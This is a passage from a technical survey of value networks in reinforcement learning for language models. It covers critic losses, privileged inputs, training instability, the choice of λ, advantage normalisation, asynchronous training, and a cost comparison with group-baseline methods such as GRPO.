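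HL-Gauss's predictions had a better overall level than the squared-error network's, but they separated successful completions from failed ones less. The average predictions can be calculated from the same numbers, since the advantage is the reward minus the prediction. The squared-error network predicted 0.773 on average in successful completions and 0.597 in failed ones, a difference of 0.176. For HL-Gauss the averages were 0.542 and 0.466, a difference of 0.076. HL-Gauss's better calibration could still help the policy where the errors vary from prefix to prefix, since subtracting one mean can't correct such errors.

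#### Why squared error is still valid

A reward that is always 0 or 1 doesn't make squared error the wrong loss. Its minimum is the mean return, which in this case is the probability of success. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, give the matching proof for two-class cross-entropy. If returns between 0 and 1 have mean $V$, predicting $v$ instead of $V$ raises the expected loss by

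$$V\log\frac{V}{v}+(1-V)\log\frac{1-V}{1-v}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips, which is zero at $v=V$ and positive otherwise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both losses lead to the same predictions, so any gain from classification must come from how quickly the network approaches those predictions with limited updates and completions.

One possible reason is that, for a single token, the gradient of squared error can push the last hidden state only along the head's one weight vector, while a head with 101 outputs can combine 101 vectors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the one-hot network had the same 101-output head and scored lowest.

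Cross-entropy can also make better use of limited data when most values are near 0 or 1. Ayoub and colleagues construct a case with, say, 10,000 samples, in which nearly all come from a situation with a value of almost exactly 1 and about one comes from a fair coin flip. The learner chooses between the true function and a wrong one that is 0.0033 too low in the common situation and predicts 0 for the coin flip. If the flip comes up 0, the wrong function's squared error is 0.25 lower on that sample and only 0.11 higher on all the others combined, so squared error selects it. Its cross-entropy is 0.69 lower on the flip but about 31 higher on the others, so cross-entropy selects the true function, because it penalizes small errors near 0 or 1 much more heavily than squared error does.

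Many prefixes in mathematical solutions have success rates near 0 or 1, so this could matter for value networks. But the theory in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* is about agents that pick the action with the highest predicted value. In PPO at λ = 1, the prediction is only a baseline, and the noise it adds depends on its squared error. The paper's only experiment used a linear model to balance a simulated pendulum. Cross-entropy clearly beat squared error with a coarse set of features, but the two losses gave similar results with a finer set.

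Classification takes little extra compute to try. In *Start Classifying*, the larger head was a negligible share of the network's parameters and didn't noticeably slow training. For rewards of 0 or 1, two-class cross-entropy with a sigmoid is even simpler and keeps predictions between 0 and 1, though it did not raise average accuracy in the one direct comparison.

### Predicting the whole distribution of returns

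Distributional value networks try to learn both the mean return and how returns vary around it, whereas HL-Gauss uses bins only to improve the estimate of the mean. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a distributional value network for training with unreliable rewards, such as a reward model's scores for dialogue or answer keys produced by majority vote among a model's own answers. Three heads each predict 200 quantiles of the return, and DVPO averages their predictions. Extra terms in the loss narrow the lower tail, to limit the effect of wrongly low rewards, and widen the upper tail, to encourage exploration. The policy update uses only the mean of the quantiles.

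If the reward is either 0 or 1, the quantiles give no information beyond the mean. For example, with a success rate of 0.7, the lowest 30% of quantiles are 0 and the rest are 1. Reshaping the tails of the predicted distribution can also move its mean away from the expected return, which a baseline should estimate.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with majority-vote labels and tested it on seven sets of science and mathematics problems. DVPO averaged 39.6%, PPO 37.3% and GRPO 35.8%. DVPO's gain looks fragile, because it depended on the setting that controls the tails. DVPO reached 39.6% with this set to 0.1, but with 0, 0.05 and 0.2 it averaged 36.4%, 37.0% and 37.4%, at most 0.1 points above PPO. Much of the lead also came from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. These results give little reason to add a distributional network when the checker is reliable.

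### Inputs that the policy doesn't have

The value network is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have, called privileged information. Robotics researchers gave value networks the hidden state of a simulator as early as 2017. For language models, the text added to the value network's input can be a reference answer, a grading rubric, or other completions of the same prompt with their rewards.

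#### Which inputs keep the policy gradient unbiased

Let $z$ be the extra input. Given the prefix, the baseline's average contribution to the policy gradient is

$$\sum_z P(z\mid h_t)\,b(h_t,z)\sum_y P(y\mid h_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t).$$

If knowing $z$ doesn't change the probability of the next token, so that $P(y\mid h_t,z)=\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)$, the inner sum is zero, as for an ordinary baseline, and the extra input adds no bias. If $z$ contains information about the token the policy drew, the inner sum is generally not zero.

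If the value network received the completion's own reward as an input, it would predict that reward exactly. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

| Extra input | Unbiased? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, solution or rubric | Yes | It doesn't depend on the completion |
| Other independently sampled completions and their rewards | Yes | They don't depend on this completion's tokens |
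| Hidden state of the environment before the token | Yes | The next token hasn't affected it yet |
| Later tokens, or the completion's final length | No | Both can depend on the token |
| The completion's own reward, test results or a judge's comments | No | All can depend on the token |
| Continuations sampled from a later prefix of this completion | No | That prefix contains the token |

The average reward of a group that includes the completion also breaks the rule, but Venkatraman and colleagues show that it only multiplies the advantages by $(K-1)/K$ for a group of $K$, or 7/8 for a group of eight.

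This guarantee holds at λ = 1. At smaller λ, prediction errors can bias the gradient, as they can without extra inputs.

#### Why information the prompt already determines can help

Giving the value network a reference answer can make its task easier, even though the prompt often already determines that answer. A Sudoku prompt, for example, determines the solved grid, so a perfect value network could work it out. A real network would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution. With the solved grid in its input, it only has to compare the two grids.

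Other completions of the same prompt work similarly. They show the network how often the policy currently succeeds and what its mistakes look like, although they don't change the true value of a prefix for a fixed policy and prompt. Liang and colleagues choose pairs of attempts that make a mistake easy to find. In their example, two numbered attempts are identical through step 2 and then expand $(x-y)^2$ differently, one with $-2xy$ and the other with $-4xy$.

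Sometimes the extra input does contain new information, such as the order of a shuffled deck that the policy can't see. It can then remove uncertainty that no network restricted to the policy's inputs could. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that, in tasks with hidden state, a well-chosen part of that state can work as well as all of it, or better. The paper proposes choosing which parts to use either by a statistical dependence test before training or by measuring afterwards how much each part improves the value predictions. A language-model developer can make the second comparison with explained variance.

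#### Where extra inputs improved the policy

Extra inputs to the value network gave the highest training reward in all four experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, but the gains varied widely. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, the extra input was the correct answer. With one completion per prompt, the runs with and without the answer did equally well for a long time, but the run without it levelled off earlier. With eight completions per prompt, the gain was smaller.

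On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's input or output, the value network also received the three other completions in the group with their rewards. It had done slightly worse than the group mean without them, but this change put it ahead, and its lead grew during training. The improvement required no information specific to the task.

The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the ordinary value network did worse than the group mean. The policy solved Sudoku one cell at a time, in attempts of up to 32,768 tokens. The improvements in explained variance followed the same order, smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight completions and largest on Sudoku. All these comparisons use training reward, so they don't show whether the policies improved on new problems.

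Qi and colleagues gave the value network the reference answers and found that the effect on new problems depended on the size of the training set. With 1,460 training problems, the answers raised explained variance and made the training reward rise faster. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined. This fits a policy that learns a small training set sooner and then overfits it. With about 40,300 problems, the answers improved both training speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped modestly, although only 7,300 problems had one.

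Better predictions did not always lead to a better policy. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, showing the rubric to the value network raised its explained variance but not the policy's reward. Wei and colleagues found a larger mismatch in mathematics. At the last token, a value network with extra information explained 97% of the variance in returns, compared with 53% for an ordinary one. The policies trained with these two networks differed in accuracy on held-out problems by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096, averaged over three seeds.

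This is probably because of where the improvement occurred. The two networks were almost equally accurate near the start of a completion, and the gap widened towards the end. By the last token the policy has already written its answer, so a network with the reference can compare the two almost as well as the checker can. Its final predictions are then very accurate, but the decisions that determined the answer came earlier. Sudoku is different because the solved grid can reveal a wrong entry at the turn when the policy makes it. A developer should therefore look at explained variance by position before concluding that an extra input will help.

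### Reasoning before predicting

An ordinary value network makes each prediction in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this may be too little computation to judge a partial solution. They cite a theoretical result that some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A transformer of fixed depth probably can't compute such functions in one pass, but writing out intermediate steps removes that limit. The result is about the hardest cases, and it doesn't show that the values of ordinary mathematical solutions are among them.

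GenAC keeps the language model's normal output layer in its value network. It divides each completion into segments of about 120 tokens. At the end of a segment, the value network reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and gives a score from 0 to 10, which GenAC divides by ten. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, because values depend on the policy.

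The score is sampled text, so the program can't train it by differentiating a squared error. It uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$ for a prediction $\hat v$ and an observed outcome $r$. For a prefix with value $V$ and outcomes of 0 or 1, the expected reward is

$$1-(\hat v-V)^2-V(1-V),$$

so the best score is the available one closest to the value. If the value is 0.3, a score of 3 earns 0.79 on average and a score of 5 earns 0.75. The lesson is the same as in squared-error regression, learned by trial and error.

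#### Accuracy of the predictions

Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained value networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds and compared the predictions with the results of 16 continuations per prefix. Ordinary networks had similar errors at every size but varied sharply between seeds. GenAC's errors were lower, fell as the network grew, and varied less between seeds.

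At 8 billion parameters, the ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.067 and GenAC had 0.053. Noise in the reference values accounts for up to 0.016 of each error. GenAC's advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. On graduate-level science questions, its error was 0.030, compared with 0.058 for the ordinary network.

Most of the accuracy came from training on the policy's observed returns. Without this training, GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 when prompted to estimate the values, despite its strong reasoning. This was more than twice the error of the trained 8-billion-parameter network. GPT-5 also wrote example reasoning for GenAC's initial fine-tuning, but skipping that stage raised the final error only from 0.051 to 0.056.

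GenAC was also better at comparing possible next segments. Among eight segments sampled from the same point, it gave the top score to the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary network and 12.5% for guessing. Its scoring scale may contribute to its errors, because steps of 0.1 can't represent the differences of a few hundredths that often separate neighbouring prefixes.

#### The effect on the policy

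In full training runs on mathematics, GenAC averaged 51.9% over six benchmarks. Over three runs each, VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary pretrained value network, averaged 50.9%, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. The best VC-PPO run reached 51.2%. Shan and colleagues describe GenAC as clearly distinguished from both, but they report only one GenAC run, and its 0.7-point lead over the best baseline run is too small to establish that GenAC is better. More encouragingly, GenAC's lead was growing late in training.

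GenAC needed about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, by the paper's estimate. Most of the extra computation goes into generating and training on about 33 pieces of reasoning for a 4,000-token completion. With ten segments per completion, the same formula gives about 1.3 times PPO's computation, but the paper doesn't test how much accuracy the policy would lose.

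## Keeping value errors from destabilising the policy

A value network learns from returns sampled before the policy's latest update, so its predictions always lag slightly behind the current policy's values. The next batch normally corrects the lag. Training becomes unstable when prediction errors degrade the policy faster than new returns can correct them.

Hou and colleagues consider this mutual dependence the main source of instability when training uses one completion per prompt. The cycle runs as follows:

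1. An update raises the policy's success rate on some problems from 0.5 to 0.7, and the policy starts to write in ways that were rare in earlier batches.
2. The value network still predicts about 0.5 for these problems, and its predictions for the unfamiliar text may be further off.
3. The program computes advantages from these predictions. At λ = 1, a successful completion gets 0.5 instead of 0.3, and a failed one gets −0.5 instead of −0.7.
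4. The optimiser updates the policy with these advantages, so part of the change is a mistake.
5. The next batch contains more unfamiliar text, and the predictions are worse.

At λ = 1, value errors only add noise. When λ is below 1, they can also give a useless phrase a positive advantage, so the policy writes it more often. Training the value network on the new completions corrects the error if the network learns quickly enough, but a policy that changes quickly may already be writing another phrase that the network overrates.

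### Signs in the training logs

No single measurement identifies the cycle, since each warning sign can also have a harmless cause.

| Logged quantity | Sign of trouble | Harmless cause of a similar change |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss | Jumps, or climbs for many batches | Success rate nearing 50%, which makes returns noisier |
| Reward | Drops suddenly | A batch of harder prompts |
| Completion length | Changes sharply | The policy dropping useless steps or adding useful ones |
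| Entropy | Falls towards zero, or keeps climbing | A slow decline as the policy becomes more confident |
| Policy gradient norm | Rises and stays high | Smaller minibatches |

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is near zero when the policy almost always chooses the same token. *Unlocking the Critic* counts a run as collapsed if entropy falls below 35% of its average over the first ten steps, and as diverging if it rises above 180% of that average. In a healthy PPO run from the same paper, entropy fell from 0.32 to 0.25, or 78% of its starting value, over 300 steps. These limits don't detect every failure, because in some runs accuracy declined while entropy stayed steady.

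A jump in the value loss can be a result of a policy collapse as well as a cause. If the policy starts writing unfinished sentences and the reward drops from 2 to −1, a value network that had correctly predicted 2 now has a squared error of 9.

### Restarting with a fresh value network

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in an appendix to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that they struggled to keep PPO stable. Their models would suddenly start refusing to answer or replying in incomplete sentences, while completions became shorter and the reward dropped. The value loss rose sharply before or at the same time as the collapse. Raising, lowering or gradually changing the value network's learning rate made no significant difference.

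They then borrowed a technique from the pretraining of Google's PaLM, whose developers went back to an earlier checkpoint after a spike in the loss. When a PPO run collapsed, the team returned to the policy from three iterations earlier, started a new value network, and trained only that network for one iteration. Training usually collapsed again after 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the policy had reached a much higher reward.

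The restart is weak evidence that the old value network was at fault, because it also undid three iterations of policy changes. The team reports no run that restored the same earlier policy but kept the old value network. The second collapse suggests that the fresh network delayed the problem without removing its cause.

Limiting how far the policy moved also helped. As Lin and colleagues lowered the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.3 to 0.05, the final reward rose. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching as high a reward. They saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) also tuned the KL coefficient to stabilise PPO on text games and dialogues, and added a loss for imitating example conversations.

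### Is the value network or the policy update to blame?

Yuan and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse on long reasoning tasks to errors in the value estimates. They cite biased initial predictions and a final reward that fades before it reaches early tokens. In the *VAPO* ablation, removing only the value network's pretraining made training collapse, which supports their explanation. *Unlocking the Critic* argues instead that the instability comes from how developers update the policy.

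#### One gradient step per batch

*Unlocking the Critic* bases its argument on 74 of its own training runs on mathematics, each lasting at least 60 steps. A run counted as failed if its entropy crossed either of the limits above.

| Gradient steps per batch | Completions per batch | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one | 256 to 1,024 | 29 | 23 |
| One | 1,024 | 25 | 0 |
| One | Other sizes | 20 | 8 |

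The largest group of runs with several steps per batch took eight steps on each batch of 256 completions, and 12 of its 15 runs failed. Runs with one step on 1,024 completions had a median final gradient norm of 0.10, compared with 0.27 to 0.89 for the groups with several steps. With a single step, the policy being updated is the one that wrote the completions, so PPO's probability ratio is 1 and the clip never acts. The stability therefore came from small steps averaged over many completions.

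The table doesn't separate the effect of taking more steps from the effect of noisier steps. Splitting 256 completions into eight minibatches leaves 32 per step, which makes each gradient about 2.8 times as noisy as one averaged over all 256. *VAPO* used minibatches of 512 drawn from 8,192 completions, which apparently means 16 steps per batch, and reports no crashes. Several steps per batch can evidently work when each minibatch is large.

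The runs also differed in starting policy, length limit, clip range and reward. The researchers checked two of these differences. Failures occurred with three different starting policies, and all eight runs that combined several steps with the final recipe's clip range failed. But the group with one step on 1,024 completions also contained the runs with the final recipe's reward, which may be part of the reason no run in that group failed.

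Some of the failed runs used a frozen value network to supply the reward, so instability in training that network can't have caused those failures. Value errors still could have, because a frozen network's predictions go out of date as the policy changes, and the policy can learn to exploit a reward based on them.

Even a perfectly controlled version of this comparison would not settle whether the value network caused the instability. Smaller policy changes should also help if outdated value predictions are the cause, because the predictions then go out of date more slowly. The results are good evidence that smaller policy changes reduce instability, but weaker evidence that the value network was not at fault.

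#### Limiting the change in probability

PPO's clip limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so it restricts changes in probability much more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside the range, although the policy has moved only about 1% of its probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.808, which is within the range, although the policy has moved 19% of its probability to other tokens.

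Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits the absolute change. In its simplest form, the limit is

$$\big|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)\big|\le\delta.$$

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO drops a token's gradient only if the policy is already past the limit and the update would push it further past. With a limit of δ = 0.1, a rare token's probability could rise from near zero to about 0.1, but a common token's could fall from 0.99 only to 0.89.

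The DPPO paper found DPPO more stable than versions of GRPO, which have no value network. A run can therefore become unstable without any value errors. One reason is that the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. For rare tokens, the ratio between these probabilities fluctuates widely even before the first update.

#### Changing one side at a time

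In the test by Qi and colleagues on 1,460 solvable problems, replacing PPO's clip with DPPO's stopped the collapse at λ = 1. The value network's design, targets and learning rate stayed the same, so the policy update determined whether training collapsed. The value predictions may still have been inaccurate, because a better limit on policy changes can also contain the damage from noisy advantages.

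The instability that returned at λ = 0.99 suggests that value errors were the cause, since the limit on policy changes was the same. At this stage λ applied to both the advantages and the regression targets, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the instability, but either way errors in the value network's predictions would be involved. Training also recovered after the team bounded those predictions, which supports the same explanation.

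These results suggest that the two diagnoses describe different parts of the same loop. Value errors produce bad advantages, and a loose policy update turns them into large policy changes that make the next value predictions worse. Either better value estimates or tighter policy updates can keep these errors from growing. The evidence is thin, since the comparisons used one small model and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The PPO run also normalised the advantages in each batch, which can itself amplify noise once the policy has learned the training set.

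A developer whose run fails can test possible causes by restarting from a checkpoint saved shortly before the failure and changing one thing at a time. If setting λ = 1 prevents the failure, bootstrapping from wrong predictions was probably responsible. If the run still fails when the baseline is a simple average reward, value errors aren't needed to explain the failure, and larger minibatches, fewer steps or DPPO are better remedies. Each test needs a few random seeds, because an unstable run can also avoid failure by chance.

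### Adapting λ to the length of the completion

With a fixed λ below 1, the final reward has much less weight in the early advantages of a long completion than in those of a short one. *VAPO* addresses this by making λ depend on the completion's length $L$. In GAE, the weights on successive one-step surprises add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of tokens that an advantage looks ahead. Setting this number to a fixed multiple α of the length gives

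$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

This λ applies only to the policy's advantages. The value targets keep λ = 1. At the first token, the final reward's weight is about

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big)^{L}\approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which hardly depends on the length.

| α | λ at 1,000 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
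|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00005 |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

The choice of α matters as much as the formula. *VAPO* used 0.05, and removing the length rule lowered its 2024 AIME score from 60 to 45. Even with the rule, the final reward had almost no direct weight at the first token, so the gain must have come from the longer horizon, which was 500 tokens in a completion of 10,000, compared with 20 at a fixed λ of 0.95. Hou and colleagues used an α of 1.5, which relies much less on the value network, and Wei and colleagues tested 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5.

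On the small solvable set, Qi and colleagues compared the length rule (α = 0.4) with two fixed values of λ. With λ = 0.99, the policy learned the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME declined after an early peak. Setting λ = 1 avoided this decline but slowed training. The length rule was the best compromise, since it trained faster than λ = 1 and had a smaller decline than λ = 0.99.

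The formula needs a lower limit for very short completions, since $\alpha L$ must be greater than 1. With α = 0.05, a completion of 20 tokens gives λ = 0, and a shorter one gives a negative λ.

The length rule can also introduce a bias that a fixed λ doesn't have, even when the value network is exact. Suppose the policy has an even chance, 500 tokens after some prefix, of finding a short solution or going down a wrong path. Successful completions have 1,000 tokens in total and failed ones have 5,000. With α = 0.5, the value's rise of 0.5 in the short completion has a weight of 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 in the advantage at that prefix, while its fall of 0.5 in the long one has a weight of 0.9996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. The average contribution is about −0.11, although it should be zero. The bias becomes small when α is large, because both weights are then close to 1.

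### Normalising advantages by batch

Many PPO programs subtract the batch's mean advantage $\bar A$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\bar A}{\sigma_A}.$$

Normalising the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation keeps them on the same scale whether a reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 or from −3 to 12, so a developer can reuse the same settings with different rewards. Subtracting the mean also removes any constant error in the value predictions.

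The drawback appears when the policy has almost nothing left to learn. Suppose it solves every problem in a batch, so every reward is 1 and every true advantage is 0, but the value network's predictions are slightly too low by varying amounts.

| Prediction | Reward | Raw advantage | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.45 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
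| 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.34 |

The raw advantages have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so normalising them multiplies their differences by about 90. Two tokens from correct completions now have negative advantages, so the update makes them less likely. Normalisation has made meaningless prediction errors as large as the useful signal early in training, when half the completions succeed, the network predicts 0.5, and real advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 become 1 and −1.

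When Qi and colleagues removed normalisation in their small test, the training reward was about the same, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME improved. With normalisation, the largest advantages kept growing as the policy came close to solving the whole training set. Removing normalisation helped only modestly on a set of about 40,300 problems, which the policy was further from solving completely.

Normalisation doesn't always cause instability. *Unlocking the Critic* used it in its stable recipe. The PPO policy in that recipe solved 52% to 56% of its training attempts, so the batches still contained plenty of real signal. Wei and colleagues also normalised by batch in their PPO runs.

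Raw advantages help less with the Adam optimiser, because Adam scales its steps by a running estimate of gradient size and so largely restores the step size when the advantages shrink slowly. They help more when the advantages shrink faster than that estimate adjusts.

Raw advantages are a sensible default for checked answers with a known reward range, especially if the policy may come close to solving its training set. If the rewards come from a reward model with an arbitrary scale, a developer can divide the advantages by a constant measured at the start of training, which sets a convenient scale without amplifying the noise later.

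### What VAPO combined

*VAPO* changes seven parts of PPO, some in the value network and others in the policy update. It also reports ablations that remove one change at a time from the full method. The full method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for plain PPO.

| Change | What it does | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the value network before the policy moves | 11 |
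| Separate λ for the targets | Trains the value network on Monte Carlo returns | 33 |
| Length-adapted λ | Makes advantages look further ahead in long completions | 45 |
| Higher upper clip limit | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 46 |
| Equal weight per token | Stops long completions from losing influence | 53 |
| Imitation of correct answers | Adds a loss that makes successful completions more likely | 54 |
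| Repeated prompts | Samples 512 prompts 16 times each instead of 8,192 prompts once | 55 |

Removing changes to the value network's training caused the two largest drops, but the policy update mattered too. Raising the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28, with the lower limit still at 0.8, added 14 points. The higher limit is meant to prevent entropy from collapsing. When the limit is tight, likely tokens can gain much more probability than unlikely ones, and the policy stops exploring.

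The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend on one another. A developer who adds just one of them to plain PPO shouldn't expect a gain as large as its drop in the table. The full method peaked at 60 to 61 in each of three runs, which makes its overall result more reliable than most in this field.

### Training on completions from older policies

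The lag grows in asynchronous training, where some machines keep generating completions while others update the policy, so that short completions don't have to wait for long ones. A long completion may then contain text from several versions of the policy, and its return reflects a mixture of those earlier versions rather than the current policy.

Hou and colleagues designed single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO) for this setting. It samples one completion per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished. To limit the effect of text generated by earlier versions of the policy, SAO computes the ratio of each token's current probability to the one recorded when the token was generated. If the ratio is outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs), the token contributes nothing to the policy update. PPO's clip would keep the gradient of a token whose probability had moved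 in the wrong direction, but SAO drops it too.

SAO also updates the value network twice for each policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate, so that it can keep up with the policy. SAO freezes the value network's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The researchers found that the value network's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and that most of the excess came from these layers.

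The SAO experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solves mathematical problems using Python. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2025 AIME and BeyondAIME, another set of competition-level problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one value update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO without frozen attention | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| SAO with only the token masking | 94.2 | 71.5 |
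| GRPO with the token masking | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| VAPO without the token masking | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of each prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The masking seems to have provided most of the stability. Without it, VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps and GRPO after about 160. GRPO has no value network, yet masking stabilised it too, so old completions can destabilise the policy update even without value errors.

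The evidence for the changes to the value network is less clear. A second value update led to noticeably higher explained variance after about 400 steps, which is consistent with the network having lagged. But freezing attention raised the AIME score by 6.7 points and the BeyondAIME score by only 0.3. If the version with only masking lacks both changes, as its name suggests, adding either one alone improved one test and worsened the other. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise. Freezing attention also produced smaller and smoother gradients, but they are smaller partly because fewer layers contribute to the total.

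To reduce noise between tokens, the team tried giving each of the model's turns a single value, either the average prediction over the turn or the prediction at its last token. After 400 steps, these versions scored lower on the AIME (85.8% and 87.3%) than the version with ordinary token-level values (89.8%).

A separate experiment shows how lag affects a simpler baseline. The researchers trained a model to write in a style that a judge rewarded, and changed the preferred style twice during training. One version used SAO's value network, and the other subtracted the average of the last 128 rewards. After each change, that average still included rewards earned under the old preference, so it was temporarily wrong. The version with the value network recovered faster and reached higher rewards.

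SAO needs a well-pretrained value network because it samples only one completion per prompt and so has no group average to use as a baseline. *Li²SAO* (2026) argues that without large-scale pretraining, the network's initial predictions are badly calibrated, and the resulting errors in the advantages become the central problem.

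## Deciding whether a value network is worth training

A developer can avoid the second network by sampling each prompt several times and comparing the rewards. If $K$ completions of one prompt earn $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the group-mean and leave-one-out advantages of every token in completion $i$ are

$$\hat A_i^{\text{mean}}=R_i-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j,\qquad \hat A_i^{\text{LOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

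At a fixed group size, the two differ only by a constant factor, so the choice between them hardly matters. The original GRPO also divides the group-mean advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to rare successes and rare failures. If one completion in 16 succeeds, the division raises its advantage from 0.94 to 3.9. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division.

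If every completion in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. When 90% of completions succeed, about 43% of groups of eight contain only successes, and the tokens generated for those groups don't change the policy.

### Credit in the middle of a completion

Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and four completions earn 1, 0, 1 and 0. In the second completion, a good set-up raises the chance of success to 0.8, then a sign error lowers it to 0.1. The rest of the calculation follows correctly from the wrong equation and gives a wrong answer. The table gives the advantages for this completion, treating each part as one step and assuming an exact value network.

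| Part of the completion | Group mean | Leave-one-out | Value network, λ = 1 | Value network, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Sign error | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Remaining calculation | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Only the last column measures the credit for the good set-up alone. The other columns include the effect of everything that happened afterwards, so they are right only on average. Since 80% of completions with this set-up succeed, its average advantage against a baseline of 0.5 is also 0.3.

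At λ = 1, the value network helps by reducing noise. After the sign error, one completion in ten still succeeds, and the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 but 0.09 with a baseline of 0.1. The steps after the error therefore receive much smaller random updates with the lower baseline.

### What each method costs

Training a network with Adam in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A 4-billion-parameter value network therefore needs about 64 GB across the GPUs, not counting activations. It also roughly doubles the computation outside generation, because the program runs a forward pass and an update on two networks of equal size instead of one. For a model of this size on eight GPUs, *Unlocking the Critic* reports a median step of 582 seconds, of which generation took 181 seconds, the policy's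 passes 203 and the value network's 189.

A value network adds proportionally less compute when training agents, because sampling their attempts takes most of the time. In *PEARL* (2026), sampling took 81.8% of the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model learning software tasks, even though sampling had four times as many GPUs as training. Wei and colleagues estimate that generation takes about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours on terminal tasks. If training accounts for the other 20%, a value network adds roughly 20% to the total GPU-hours. Needing about a sixth fewer completions would offset that increase.

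Group-mean methods need several completions per prompt instead of a value network. At a fixed batch size, sampling 16 completions per prompt leaves room for a sixteenth as many prompts as sampling one. Each added completion also improves the baseline less than the last. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that, when each completion has a 50% chance of success, going from eight completions to 16 lowers the standard error of the leave-one-out baseline only from 0.19 to 0.13.

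Groups can also add waiting time, because a group isn't finished until its longest completion is. If 5% of completions are very long, a group of four has a 19% chance of containing at least one of them, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance. In *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing*, Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that the ratio of the longest completion to the average one rose throughout training at every group size they tried. To reduce the waiting, they use a controller that switches between groups of 4, 8 and 16, with smaller groups when lengths vary more.

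A value network helps with this wait in asynchronous training, but not in fully synchronous training, where the update needs the whole batch and therefore its slowest completion. In the asynchronous framework *MOLT* (2026), a slow completion delays only its own group, but the finished members of that group still have to wait while the policy changes. With a value network, a completion can be sampled on its own and enter training as soon as it finishes, which is one reason Hou and colleagues use a value network in SAO.

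### How batch size changes the comparison

Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to find out when each does better. They varied the batch size, how far PPO bootstraps from the value network, and the length and type of task. Both methods used the same policy objective, and the value networks received privileged inputs and trained on Monte Carlo targets.

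#### Direction and noise

Their explanation concerns the direction of the estimated policy gradient. They focus on direction because optimisers such as Adam largely ignore the gradient's size. Two numbers describe each method:

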